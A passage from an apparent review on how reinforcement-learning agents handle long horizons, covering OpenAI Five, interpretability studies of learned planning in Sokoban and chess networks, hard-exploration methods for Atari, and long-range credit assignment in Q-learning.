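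In their experiments, complete MuZero agents did substantially better with search than without it throughout training, which seems at odds with the small effect that Hamrick and colleagues measured. One explanation they mention is that search cannot improve a policy that is already optimal. How much search adds would then depend on the game and on how much the policy still has to learn.

### Playing without search

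Several well-known systems did not use search. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) traces this line of work back to DQN, which DeepMind researchers used in 2013 to reach superhuman scores on some Atari games. DQN learned to estimate the return of every available action from the images on the screen. Like the corridor agent, it usually took the action with the highest estimate, so any foresight it had was in those estimates. It did poorly on games in which rewards were rare and hard to find.

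AlphaStar reached professional level at StarCraft II, a war game in which the players build bases and armies and can't see the whole map. It chose its actions with a recurrent network trained with a policy gradient and a learned value function. During training, the value function also received information about the parts of the map hidden from the policy. AlphaStar learned in a league of agents, some of which trained specifically to beat certain others. Its training also used statistics from recorded human matches to guide decisions such as the order in which it put up buildings, so its success is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do alone.

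OpenAI Five, the subject of the 2021 study, learned without human games. It played *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five players try to destroy a building, called the ancient, in each other's base. Each player controls a character, or hero, and collects gold to make it stronger. A match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted every four frames, or 0.133 seconds, so it made roughly 20,000 decisions in a match, over 100 times as many as in a game of Go. For each decision, it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions.

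Five copies of one recurrent network with about 159 million weights controlled the five heroes. The network had no explicit model of the game and did not simulate future moves. It trained by playing against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest.

### Lengthening OpenAI Five's horizon

The researchers measured the effective horizon in seconds of game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

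where T is 0.133 seconds. For most of the work on this question, H was 180 seconds, with γ about 0.9993. That is about 1,350 decisions, but still a small part of a match. For a choice made at the start, a victory 45 minutes later had a weight of about 0.0000003. If the only reward had been for winning, the early game would have gone almost untrained.

To test longer horizons, the researchers took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon, continued its training with different values of γ, and measured how often each new version beat the original agent. Longer horizons, up to the longest tried (6 to 12 minutes), gave higher win rates than continued training at 180 seconds, though the gains became smaller. A 12-minute horizon covers about 5,400 decisions and gives a victory 45 minutes away a weight of about 2.4%.

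Berner and colleagues conclude that the training could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. This is probably right, and it is more impressive because each training sample contained only 16 steps, or about two seconds, and the updates relied mainly on the actual rewards of the next few seconds. Later rewards could influence what the network learned to do only through the value estimates, which passed their effect back a little at a time, as in temporal-difference learning.

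But H describes the weights in the training objective, not how far ahead the network predicted. With a longer horizon, winning also counts for more relative to small rewards along the way, so the agent may have improved because its objective came closer to the real aim of the game. That would still improve its foresight, but not necessarily its planning. The experiment also began with a skilled agent, because the researchers didn't expect one trained from scratch to plan over long horizons, so it doesn't show that a beginner would learn faster with a 12-minute horizon.

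### The matches, and the help OpenAI Five had

In April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport when it beat OG 2–0 in a best-of-three match. A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them before play had properly begun. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

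The public games are better evidence of broad skill than the match against OG, because 3,193 teams could look for a weakness. But everyone played a restricted version of *Dota 2*, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without several items that let a player control more than one unit.

The researchers also helped the system with planning by writing scripts that decided the order in which heroes bought items and acquired abilities. The policy therefore didn't have to choose what to buy next, which is one of the longer-term decisions in the game because gold spent now can't go towards something better later. The researchers thought the agent might eventually do better without the scripts, but they didn't need to test this.

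The reward mattered even more. Team members who knew the game designed it to give the agent points for events such as collecting resources or killing enemy heroes, as well as for winning. They report that the intermediate rewards were important for successful training. In effect, people had already worked out which events in the next few seconds tend to lead to victory much later, so the agent didn't have to learn a chain of 20,000 decisions from the final result alone, as AlphaGo Zero did with its chains of a few hundred.

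Training ran for 180 days over ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (roughly 7 × 10²² operations). Part of this was due to developing the system while it trained. A second agent, trained with the finished design, still needed two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and it won over 98% of its games against the first.

OpenAI Five's play changed during training in a way that suggests growing foresight. Early on, it favoured large fights over gathering resources, and either won within 20 minutes or fell behind and couldn't recover. Later, when it was behind, it avoided fights and gathered resources. The final version still used up its resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Its horizon may have been too short to make waiting worthwhile, or people may wait too long. Its results also don't show whether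 it had an attack in mind, in any sense, before its heroes set off, because evidence of that would have to come from the network's hidden state.

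## Did policies trained without search plan internally?

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2* without simulating future moves, and AlphaGo Zero's network played strong Go even without search. Such a network might work out a plan internally between receiving its input and choosing an action. Or it might apply a large number of rules of thumb, each linking a feature of the current situation to an action that usually worked in training. It would then act as if it had looked ahead, without representing any future moves internally.

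An agent could play well with or without planning, so researchers have had to look inside the networks. If a network plans, its internal activity should contain information about later moves. That information should improve as the network computes, and changing it should change the agent's later actions.

### Reading a plan and changing it

As a network processes a board, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict, for example, whether the agent will later push a box left off a certain square. They fit the probe to activations and the agent's later actions from many levels, then test it on other levels.

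The probe has to be simple. The board and the policy together largely determine what the agent will do, so a powerful enough probe could compute the future moves by itself, even if the network hadn't. A useful control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw board. If that probe predicts the moves much less accurately, the network must have done most of the computation.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe's output switches from "right" to "down", then check whether the agent later pushes the box down. This test also needs a control, because any large disturbance can change what a network does. The most informative interventions concern squares that the agent won't reach for some time, since even a network with no plan must represent its next move somewhere.

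### A network laid out like the board

Guez and colleagues built their agent around Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers keeps a short list of numbers for every square and updates them from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The network runs through the three layers three times before each move, for nine updates in total, and carries the result over to the next move. A shortcut also gives every square a summary of the whole board. The design includes no procedure for simulating or comparing moves.

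The researchers compared it with several other networks on Sokoban levels that none of them had trained on.

| Network | Weights | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep network without memory) | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| Agent with a built-in imagination module | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
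| Recurrent network without a board layout | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |

The imagination module simulates possible futures with a learned model and passes the results to the policy. The paper that introduced it reported 90%, but with a pre-trained model and new levels generated throughout training. Even 90% is below the result for the ResNet, which has no explicit planning machinery and can't carry a plan from one move to the next. A value iteration network, whose layers imitate a classical planning method, solved only 56%. So planning machinery wasn't necessary for a high score, and a high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning.

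The best DRC agents solved 95% of a set of medium levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times, and 80% of a set of hard levels. An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard set, but it took 10 hours, while the DRC agent alone took less than 48 minutes.

The DRC also did well on the three behavioural tests of planning. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% when it moved from training levels with four boxes to levels with seven, compared with 34% for the agent with the imagination module in an earlier study. With only 10,000 training levels, it solved 6.5% fewer new levels than training levels. When the researchers made it stand still before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium levels, whereas a recurrent network without the board layout did not improve.

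A reduced DRC with one layer and one round of updating had nearly as many weights as the larger DRC, but its performance fell 18.5% on levels with seven boxes, and the gap between its scores on training and new levels was 33.5%. The larger DRC's advantage therefore came mostly from doing more computation before each move, which is consistent with planning. But the extra computation might simply have helped it perceive the board.

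### Arrows on the squares

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and fitted probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe had 160 weights and read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes fitted to the raw board. Letting the agent's probes read the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network stored the information about a square mostly at that square.

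When the answers were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes developed over the first few moves. Several often grew at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. The researchers compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In some levels, the network first drew a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it later did, which is hard to explain if the extra time only helped the network perceive the board.

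To test whether the network used these arrows, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's "never" pattern to the squares on the short route and its direction pattern to the first step of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Where they intervened | Walking the long way | Pushing a box the long way |
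|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% (random pattern: 33.7%) | 56.2% (random pattern: 31.5%) |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

In the control, random patterns of similar size sometimes sent the agent the long way too, but the probe's patterns did so much more often. The agent had to carry out the whole route, although the researchers had marked only its first step. After the intervention, the network's own arrows filled in the rest. However, the "never" marks made the task easier by in effect closing the short route at every step, and the levels were simple ones made for the experiment.

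Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with clearer arrows gained more from extra thinking time. This is only a correlation, but if the arrows had nothing to do with planning, there would be no obvious reason for them to develop together with the benefit from extra thinking time.

### Interventions on difficult levels

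Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on the hard set, whose levels an agent can't solve by pushing each box to the nearest target. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Training the original agent passed error signals back through only 20 steps at a time, so a plan can extend further than the stretch of play used in a single update.

Their intervention was more exact. For a square with activations h and a probe with weights p, the readout for a direction is the sum h·p. To raise it to a chosen level α with the smallest possible change, they replaced h with

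h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

If the readout for "up" is 12 and α is 30, the formula adds just enough of the pattern p to raise the readout to 30. If the readout is already above 30, it adds nothing. The researchers also set the readouts for the other directions to zero.

Boxes then moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures occurred when the change would have led to an obvious dead end, such as pushing a box against a wall that the box later had to leave, so the network may have been rejecting bad plans. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the interventions may have failed because they changed only one square, and the activations at the other squares still conflicted with the change. When the researchers stopped intervening,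 the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

The probe for the agent's own direction also predicted well, but interventions on that direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe finds.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The same study found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step, so the walk seems wasteful. The researchers suspected that the walk gave the network time to finish its plan before a push that it couldn't undo.

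They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most of the cycles began in the first five steps. On hard levels, plans were worse than usual when a cycle began and then improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments outside cycles. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

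They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents stood still more often, but the total steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. Some cycles are probably accidents, but a rule of thumb about the position on the board would hardly predict that standing still would replace cycles.

Extra time seems to help the agent avoid greedy moves. In levels it solved only when given six idle steps, the agent without those steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early and often blocked the other boxes. That push earned an immediate reward, and the agent needed a longer plan to find that waiting was better.

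### From arrows to weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the same network builds its plan, and did so without needing probes. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square, which makes 96 channels in total. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value at a square usually means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later moves. This lets the network store two plans for one square, for example if one box will cross it to the right and another will later cross it downwards.

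To test whether the channels mattered, the researchers erased their stored values before each update, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the earlier probe. For the agent's own movement, the rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% using the earlier probe. The probes worked less well because they gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

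The weights between these channels show how a route grows:

1. The first layers mark a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
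4. If two routes lead from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

So the network has learned part of a model of Sokoban, although nobody gave it one or trained it to predict the next board. Its weights encode which square a push leads to and which pushes are impossible. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

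### Is this search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by their definition, which requires choosing among several evaluated plans. They didn't find a separate value for each plan in the network, and extra computation helped it on different levels from those where a standard search program had to examine more positions. Bush and colleagues did call the process search, mainly because they saw the network drop bad routes.

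The path channels explain much of the disagreement. The network considers alternatives and discards routes that lead into a wall, but it compares pieces of routes square by square rather than finished plans. A route's strength doesn't measure its length or expected return. The network tends to choose shorter routes mostly because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the others. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

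The process still counts as planning by Bush and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require a comparison of finished plans. It also makes the contrast between planning and rules of thumb less sharp, because each step is a simple local rule, such as "if a box will arrive here moving right, it will probably continue right". The network forms a plan by applying such rules many times to its own earlier results, and applying them just once to the current board wouldn't produce one.

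### What OpenAI Five's hidden state revealed

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in a much larger system. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict events from OpenAI Five's hidden state, the summary that its recurrent network carries from step to step. The predictions included which enemy building the team would attack, where a hero would go, and whether the hero would soon die.

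Training used 34-second pieces of play, which were usually too short to check a decoder's longer predictions. The researchers solved this in the same way as temporal-difference learning. If the event happened within the piece, the label was a number that shrank with the time until it happened. If it didn't, the label was the decoder's own discounted prediction at the end of the piece.

The decoders could predict objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, one predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. Yet OpenAI Five's training passed error signals back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Decoders that read later versions of the network also made correct predictions further in advance. Information about distant events had therefore built up in the hidden state during training.

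Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning, but it is weaker than the Sokoban evidence because they never changed the hidden state to see whether the heroes would attack a different tower. A prediction that a tower will fall also helps estimate the return, whether or not it influences the choice of attack. The decoders could even predict the enemy's objectives, which OpenAI Five wasn't planning to carry out, so at least those predictions were forecasts rather than plans. The decoders were also more powerful than linear probes, and the study reports no comparison with decoders given the raw game state, so the decoders may have done part of the forecasting themselves.

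Some of the predictions changed in a plausible way. In the second game, a decoder predicted an attack on a tower until an enemy hero came to defend it. This change would occur if the network had dropped a plan, but also if it was only forecasting its own behaviour from the heroes' positions.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. It normally uses Monte Carlo tree search, but its policy network can also choose moves on its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied this network, a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token. Without search, the network is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

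Unlike the DRC, Leela's policy learned to match the results of tree search, so it was not trained without search even though it can play without it. If the policy looks ahead, it may have learned to do so because its training targets came from a program that did.

The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network with only rules of thumb might choose the knight move because it gives check, but one that looks ahead should also represent h4, where the rook will land two turns later.

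To test this, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but not the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced one square's activations with those from the altered position, a method called activation patching. In layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For squares not involved in the change or in White's two moves, the largest reduction in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

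They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Zeroing one number in it, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. Many of these involved a sacrifice, and those gave stronger results than the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found that Leela considers more than one line of play, and that how it looks ahead depends heavily on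 the position.

### Finding the right move and not playing it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. They applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the last one. Some of these winning moves were immediate checkmates.

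Look-ahead was working in these puzzles. Activation patching gave much the same pattern as before, and zeroing the same single number again made the correct move less likely. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. The later layers generally gave more weight to safety. After the activations were adjusted to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

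That is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the mistakes, though it may not explain all 71.7%. On a general set of puzzles, the same adjustment also solved about a third of the puzzles for which no layer had found the answer. So it does more than uncover solutions the network already had. It also makes play more aggressive, and aggressive moves are often correct in puzzles.

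When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these positions, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so the training objective didn't cause the mistakes. Positions like these are probably rare in the games the network learned from, where caution usually works. Leela therefore seems to contain both look-ahead and rules of thumb, and the rules of thumb sometimes override the look-ahead.

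### Beyond small boards

The Sokoban results establish that model-free reinforcement learning can produce a network that plans, but they give much less evidence about how often this happens. In Sokoban the player sees everything, chance plays no part, and each push affects only nearby squares. The DRC's internal state also has a position for every square, which probably makes a plan easier to learn and certainly makes it easier to find. Bush and colleagues looked for directions attached to individual squares because the game and the network both suggested them. A network without such a layout might represent a plan in a form that researchers would not think to test for.

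The findings extend somewhat beyond one network and one game. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causal plan representation in a ResNet, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pacman. Bush and colleagues write that it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The DRC's planning has limits even in Sokoban. After the 2024 study adapted the network to larger boards, it could solve simple but long zigzag levels of up to 15×15 squares, but it failed from 16×16 upwards regardless of how much computing time it had. The path-channel study got it to solve one 40×40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. Without this change, the network's longer routes faded before they were complete, so its planning method carried over to larger boards better than the trained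 network itself did.

*Dota 2* would require a different sort of plan. An exact list of moves would soon be useless, because opponents respond and much of the map is hidden. A useful plan might consist only of a tower to attack and a rough time to attack it, which is roughly the information the decoders recovered. Planning in OpenAI Five is therefore plausible, but so far interventions have supported claims of internal planning only in small, fully visible games.

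## Where did reinforcement learning's long view stop?

People who knew the game chose small rewards for OpenAI Five to receive every few seconds. Without such help, an agent may never come across the reward it needs to learn from. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the nearest reward is a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. DQN had reached superhuman scores on other Atari games, but *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that it scored 0 on this one after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

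### Rewards that random play almost never finds

DQN explored by occasionally pressing a random button. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that completely random play earns a reward in this game about once in half a million steps. The player has to get through every stage of the route, so the probabilities of passing each stage multiply, as they did for the coin-tossing agent in the corridor. A larger discount factor doesn't help if the agent never finds the reward, because there is no reward to discount.

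One remedy is to reward the agent for finding anything new. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with such a bonus saw 15 rooms of the pyramid in 50 million frames, while the same kind of agent without it saw two. But many curiosity bonuses reward whatever the agent fails to predict, and chance events stay unpredictable however often they happen. Researchers can add chance to an Atari game with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the player's choice and repeats the previous action. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports that sticky actions stopped a curious agent called BYOL-Explore almost immediately when curiosity was its only reward. A modified version, designed to disregard what nobody could have predicted, still explored most of the rooms.

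Salimans and Chen took starting points from a human demonstration rather than training their agent to copy its actions. The agent first started in front of the key, where a single jump earned the reward. They moved the starting point slightly earlier whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstrator's score from that point on, until the agent was playing from the beginning. At each stage it only had to discover a few new actions, because it could already play the rest.

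They estimate that for a task with N exact steps and two choices at each, random exploration takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps and their method on the order of N². With N = 30, that is about a billion steps compared with 900. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored 74,500 points, more than the 71,500 in the 15-minute demonstration, but training still took about 50 billion frames.

### Remembering where to go back to

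Go-Explore needs no demonstration. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier agents lost track of promising places they had reached, and that their random actions often killed them on the way back. Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating screens as the same if they look alike when shrunk to a coarse grey image. It picks one, restores the simulator to that moment, takes up to 100 random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. It also stores the best sequence of actions found so far for reaching each entry.

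On Atari games, this phase uses no trained policy. A network then learns from the stored sequences by a version of Salimans and Chen's method, with sticky actions switched on so that it can handle actions that go wrong. The final scores, also measured with sticky actions, were well above earlier ones.

| Game | Average human | Best earlier agent | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 11,618 | 43,791 |
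| *Pitfall* | 6,463 | 0 | 6,954 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 26,364 | 95,756 |
| *Skiing* | −4,336 | −10,386 | −3,660 |

When the researchers also gave the archive the player's room, position, level and keys, the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose to about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. In both versions, the program found the long sequences by searching in a simulator, and the network then learned to carry them out. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from search results, but that search used the network's own predictions.

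A robot's real surroundings can't be reset to an earlier state the way a simulator can, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a policy to return to places in the archive without restoring the simulator. With the extra information about rooms and positions, this policy averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so restoring the simulator made exploration more efficient but wasn't essential.

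The exponential number of steps thus comes from exploring at random, and isn't always a property of the task. In Salimans and Chen's simplified task, a wrong step sends the agent back to the start, but the agent can tell how far it got. A program that records the furthest point and tries both actions there would need only on the order of N² steps, even without a demonstration. A lock with N switches that gives no sign until all of them are right is harder in principle, because without some information about the code, nobody can expect to open it in far fewer than 2ᴺ attempts. Each additional switch doubles that number, so a thousand times more computation is enough for only about ten more switches.

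### Rewards that arrive late

In *Skiing*, the player races down a slope and gets a five-second penalty for each missed gate. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time. Even a bad run earns this reward, so the agent finds it easily, but it has to work out which of thousands of actions made the run slow.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection. The agent learns 32 policies with different values of γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and different bonuses for novelty. A separate algorithm tracks which combinations have recently scored well and uses those more often. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, or about 41 years of continuous play. Puigdomènech Badia and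 colleagues explain that *Skiing* requires a high γ, which makes the returns vary more, so the agent needs more data. An older agent with γ fixed at 0.9999 also beat the benchmark on *Skiing*, but became very unstable across the whole set of games.

Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57 was evaluated mostly on deterministic games, which are easier than games with sticky actions. This weakens the comparison with Go-Explore but not the point about *Skiing*, where learning from a late reward took a lot of training even under the easier conditions.

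The delay is only part of the difficulty. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task in which an agent can first look for a coloured square in a small maze. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples in another room, and finally has to choose the square of the same colour from a row of four. Looking for the first square earns nothing until the end, about 450 steps later.

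When the apples were worth nothing, agents with γ close to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth one point, they learned more slowly, and at five points they failed. The delay was the same in all three cases, but at five points the total from the apples had a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points, and this random variation hid the effect of finding the square. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise, so more computation can overcome it in principle, but the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the variance.

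### Moving the reward closer to its cause

Hung and colleagues instead used the agent's memory to credit earlier actions directly, skipping the apples in between. The agent stores what it sees and can look up earlier moments when making a decision. When it strongly recalls one, an algorithm called Temporal Value Transport increases the reward at that earlier moment by a share of the return the agent now expects. The agent then learns to look for the square almost as if it were rewarded immediately for doing so.

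This worked when the agent spent 30 or 60 seconds collecting apples, and also in a task where it had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the last. An agent with ordinary memory could learn the key task too, but only when the rewards from the apples varied little. Hung and colleagues describe the algorithm as heuristic. If a memory is irrelevant to the reward, the algorithm gives credit to the wrong moment. On one ordinary task, their agent did slightly worse with the algorithm than without it.

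*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses supervised learning to solve the same problem, starting from the fact that predicting the return of a completed run is an ordinary regression task. A recurrent network reads through the run and predicts the final return after every step. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step.

Suppose a run ends with a reward of 10 for opening a door. The network predicts 2 at the start, 8 once the agent picks up the key, and 10 when the door opens. RUDDER would then give the agent 2 points at the start, 6 for the key and 2 for the door. The total is still 10, so the best policy doesn't change, but most of the reward now arrives when the agent picks up the key. If the predictions are wrong, a final correction keeps the total right, though the agent may learn more slowly.

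In three small tasks built around delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the methods it was compared with, and its advantage grew with the delay. The advantage was smaller on Atari games. Adding RUDDER to an agent raised its final score on 29 of 52 games and lowered it on 23, although the agent did considerably better with RUDDER on four games that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards. The prediction network had difficulty with very long sequences, so the Atari experiments redistributed rewards only within 500-frame pieces.

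Later methods were often simpler. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that spreads the return evenly over all steps and another that fits the rewards using random pieces of a run.

### Why value estimates drift over long horizons

Value estimates avoid much of the noise in full returns, but errors in later estimates pass back to earlier ones. This affects Q-learning, the form of temporal-difference learning that DQN uses. Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the action with the highest estimated value at the next step. Its advantage is that it can reuse data collected by any policy, while policy gradient methods mostly need fresh data from the current one.

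Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show how the errors add up in a simple chain of H steps with no discounting. Let eₜ be the amount by which the estimate at step t exceeds the reward plus the estimate at step t + 1. If the final value is known, the total error at step t is exactly

εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁

Training reduces the individual errors, but the agent's choice depends on their sum. If the error is 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps, the average squared loss is only 0.01. If all the errors have the same sign, the estimate at the start is off by 100. If they are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the estimate is typically off by about 3.2.

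In 2025, Seohong Park argued in the post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that this accumulation stops Q-learning from solving problems that require more than perhaps 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data and computation. In next-token prediction with teacher forcing, by contrast, the targets are always true tokens, so they don't get worse as the sequence gets longer.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard methods on four sets of simulated robot tasks, which included rearranging eight cubes and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents didn't have to explore, because they learned from fixed datasets of up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual size. None of the methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight cubes. Using a network with 591 million weights, 35 times larger than before,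 didn't solve the problem either.

Accumulating value errors can't explain all of these failures, because one of the four methods that failed, behaviour cloning, doesn't estimate values. Park and colleagues suggest that the right action also becomes a more complicated function of the situation when the goal is far away. A smaller experiment isolates the value errors better. An agent had to remember the correct action in each state of a chain of 256 to 4,096 states, and any mistake sent it back to the start. As the chain grew, ordinary Q-learning got worse faster than a version whose targets included 64 actual rewards before relying on an estimate. Both versions had the same correct values to learn, but the second had to pass information through only one sixty-fourth as many estimates.

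Targets that span many steps also have a drawback. They include the effects of any bad move the recorded agent made, even if a better policy would have avoided it. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target through a recorded action only if the network's estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimates for several alternatives. They report better results than earlier methods, especially on the longest tasks, although most of the targets spanned only one or a few steps. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) instead penalises estimates that contradict each other across longer stretches of a run, which introduces some bias when the environment is random. *Transitive RL* (2025) combines estimates for shorter parts of a route into an estimate for the whole. Repeated halving would cover 1,000 steps in about ten stages, and the method did well on robot tasks longer than that.

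The word "yet" in Park's title is important because Agent57, which also learned by estimating the value of each action, eventually mastered *Skiing* with γ as high as 0.9999. Such methods can therefore handle long delays, though Agent57 needed a great deal of training to do so. Changes to the targets helped more than larger networks did, so the obstacle seems to lie largely in the learning algorithm.

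### Making fewer, longer decisions

Hierarchical reinforcement learning tries to let an agent make decisions in steps larger than single actions, much as people plan a trip to the airport without planning each muscle movement. An option is a policy for part of a task, such as "leave the room", together with rules for when it can start and when it ends. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) describes options as dividing a task into subtasks that the agent can carry out consistently. If each option lasts 50 steps, a task of 1,000 steps requires only 20 choices between options.

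Feudal networks divide the work between a manager and a worker. The manager sets a goal every few steps and learns from the task's reward, while the worker chooses individual actions and is rewarded for moving towards the goal. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) describes a similar agent, h-DQN, in which one value function chooses goals and another chooses the actions that achieve them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a goal might be to reach a particular ladder. The worker can then earn rewards long before the agent has found the key, provided the goals are useful.

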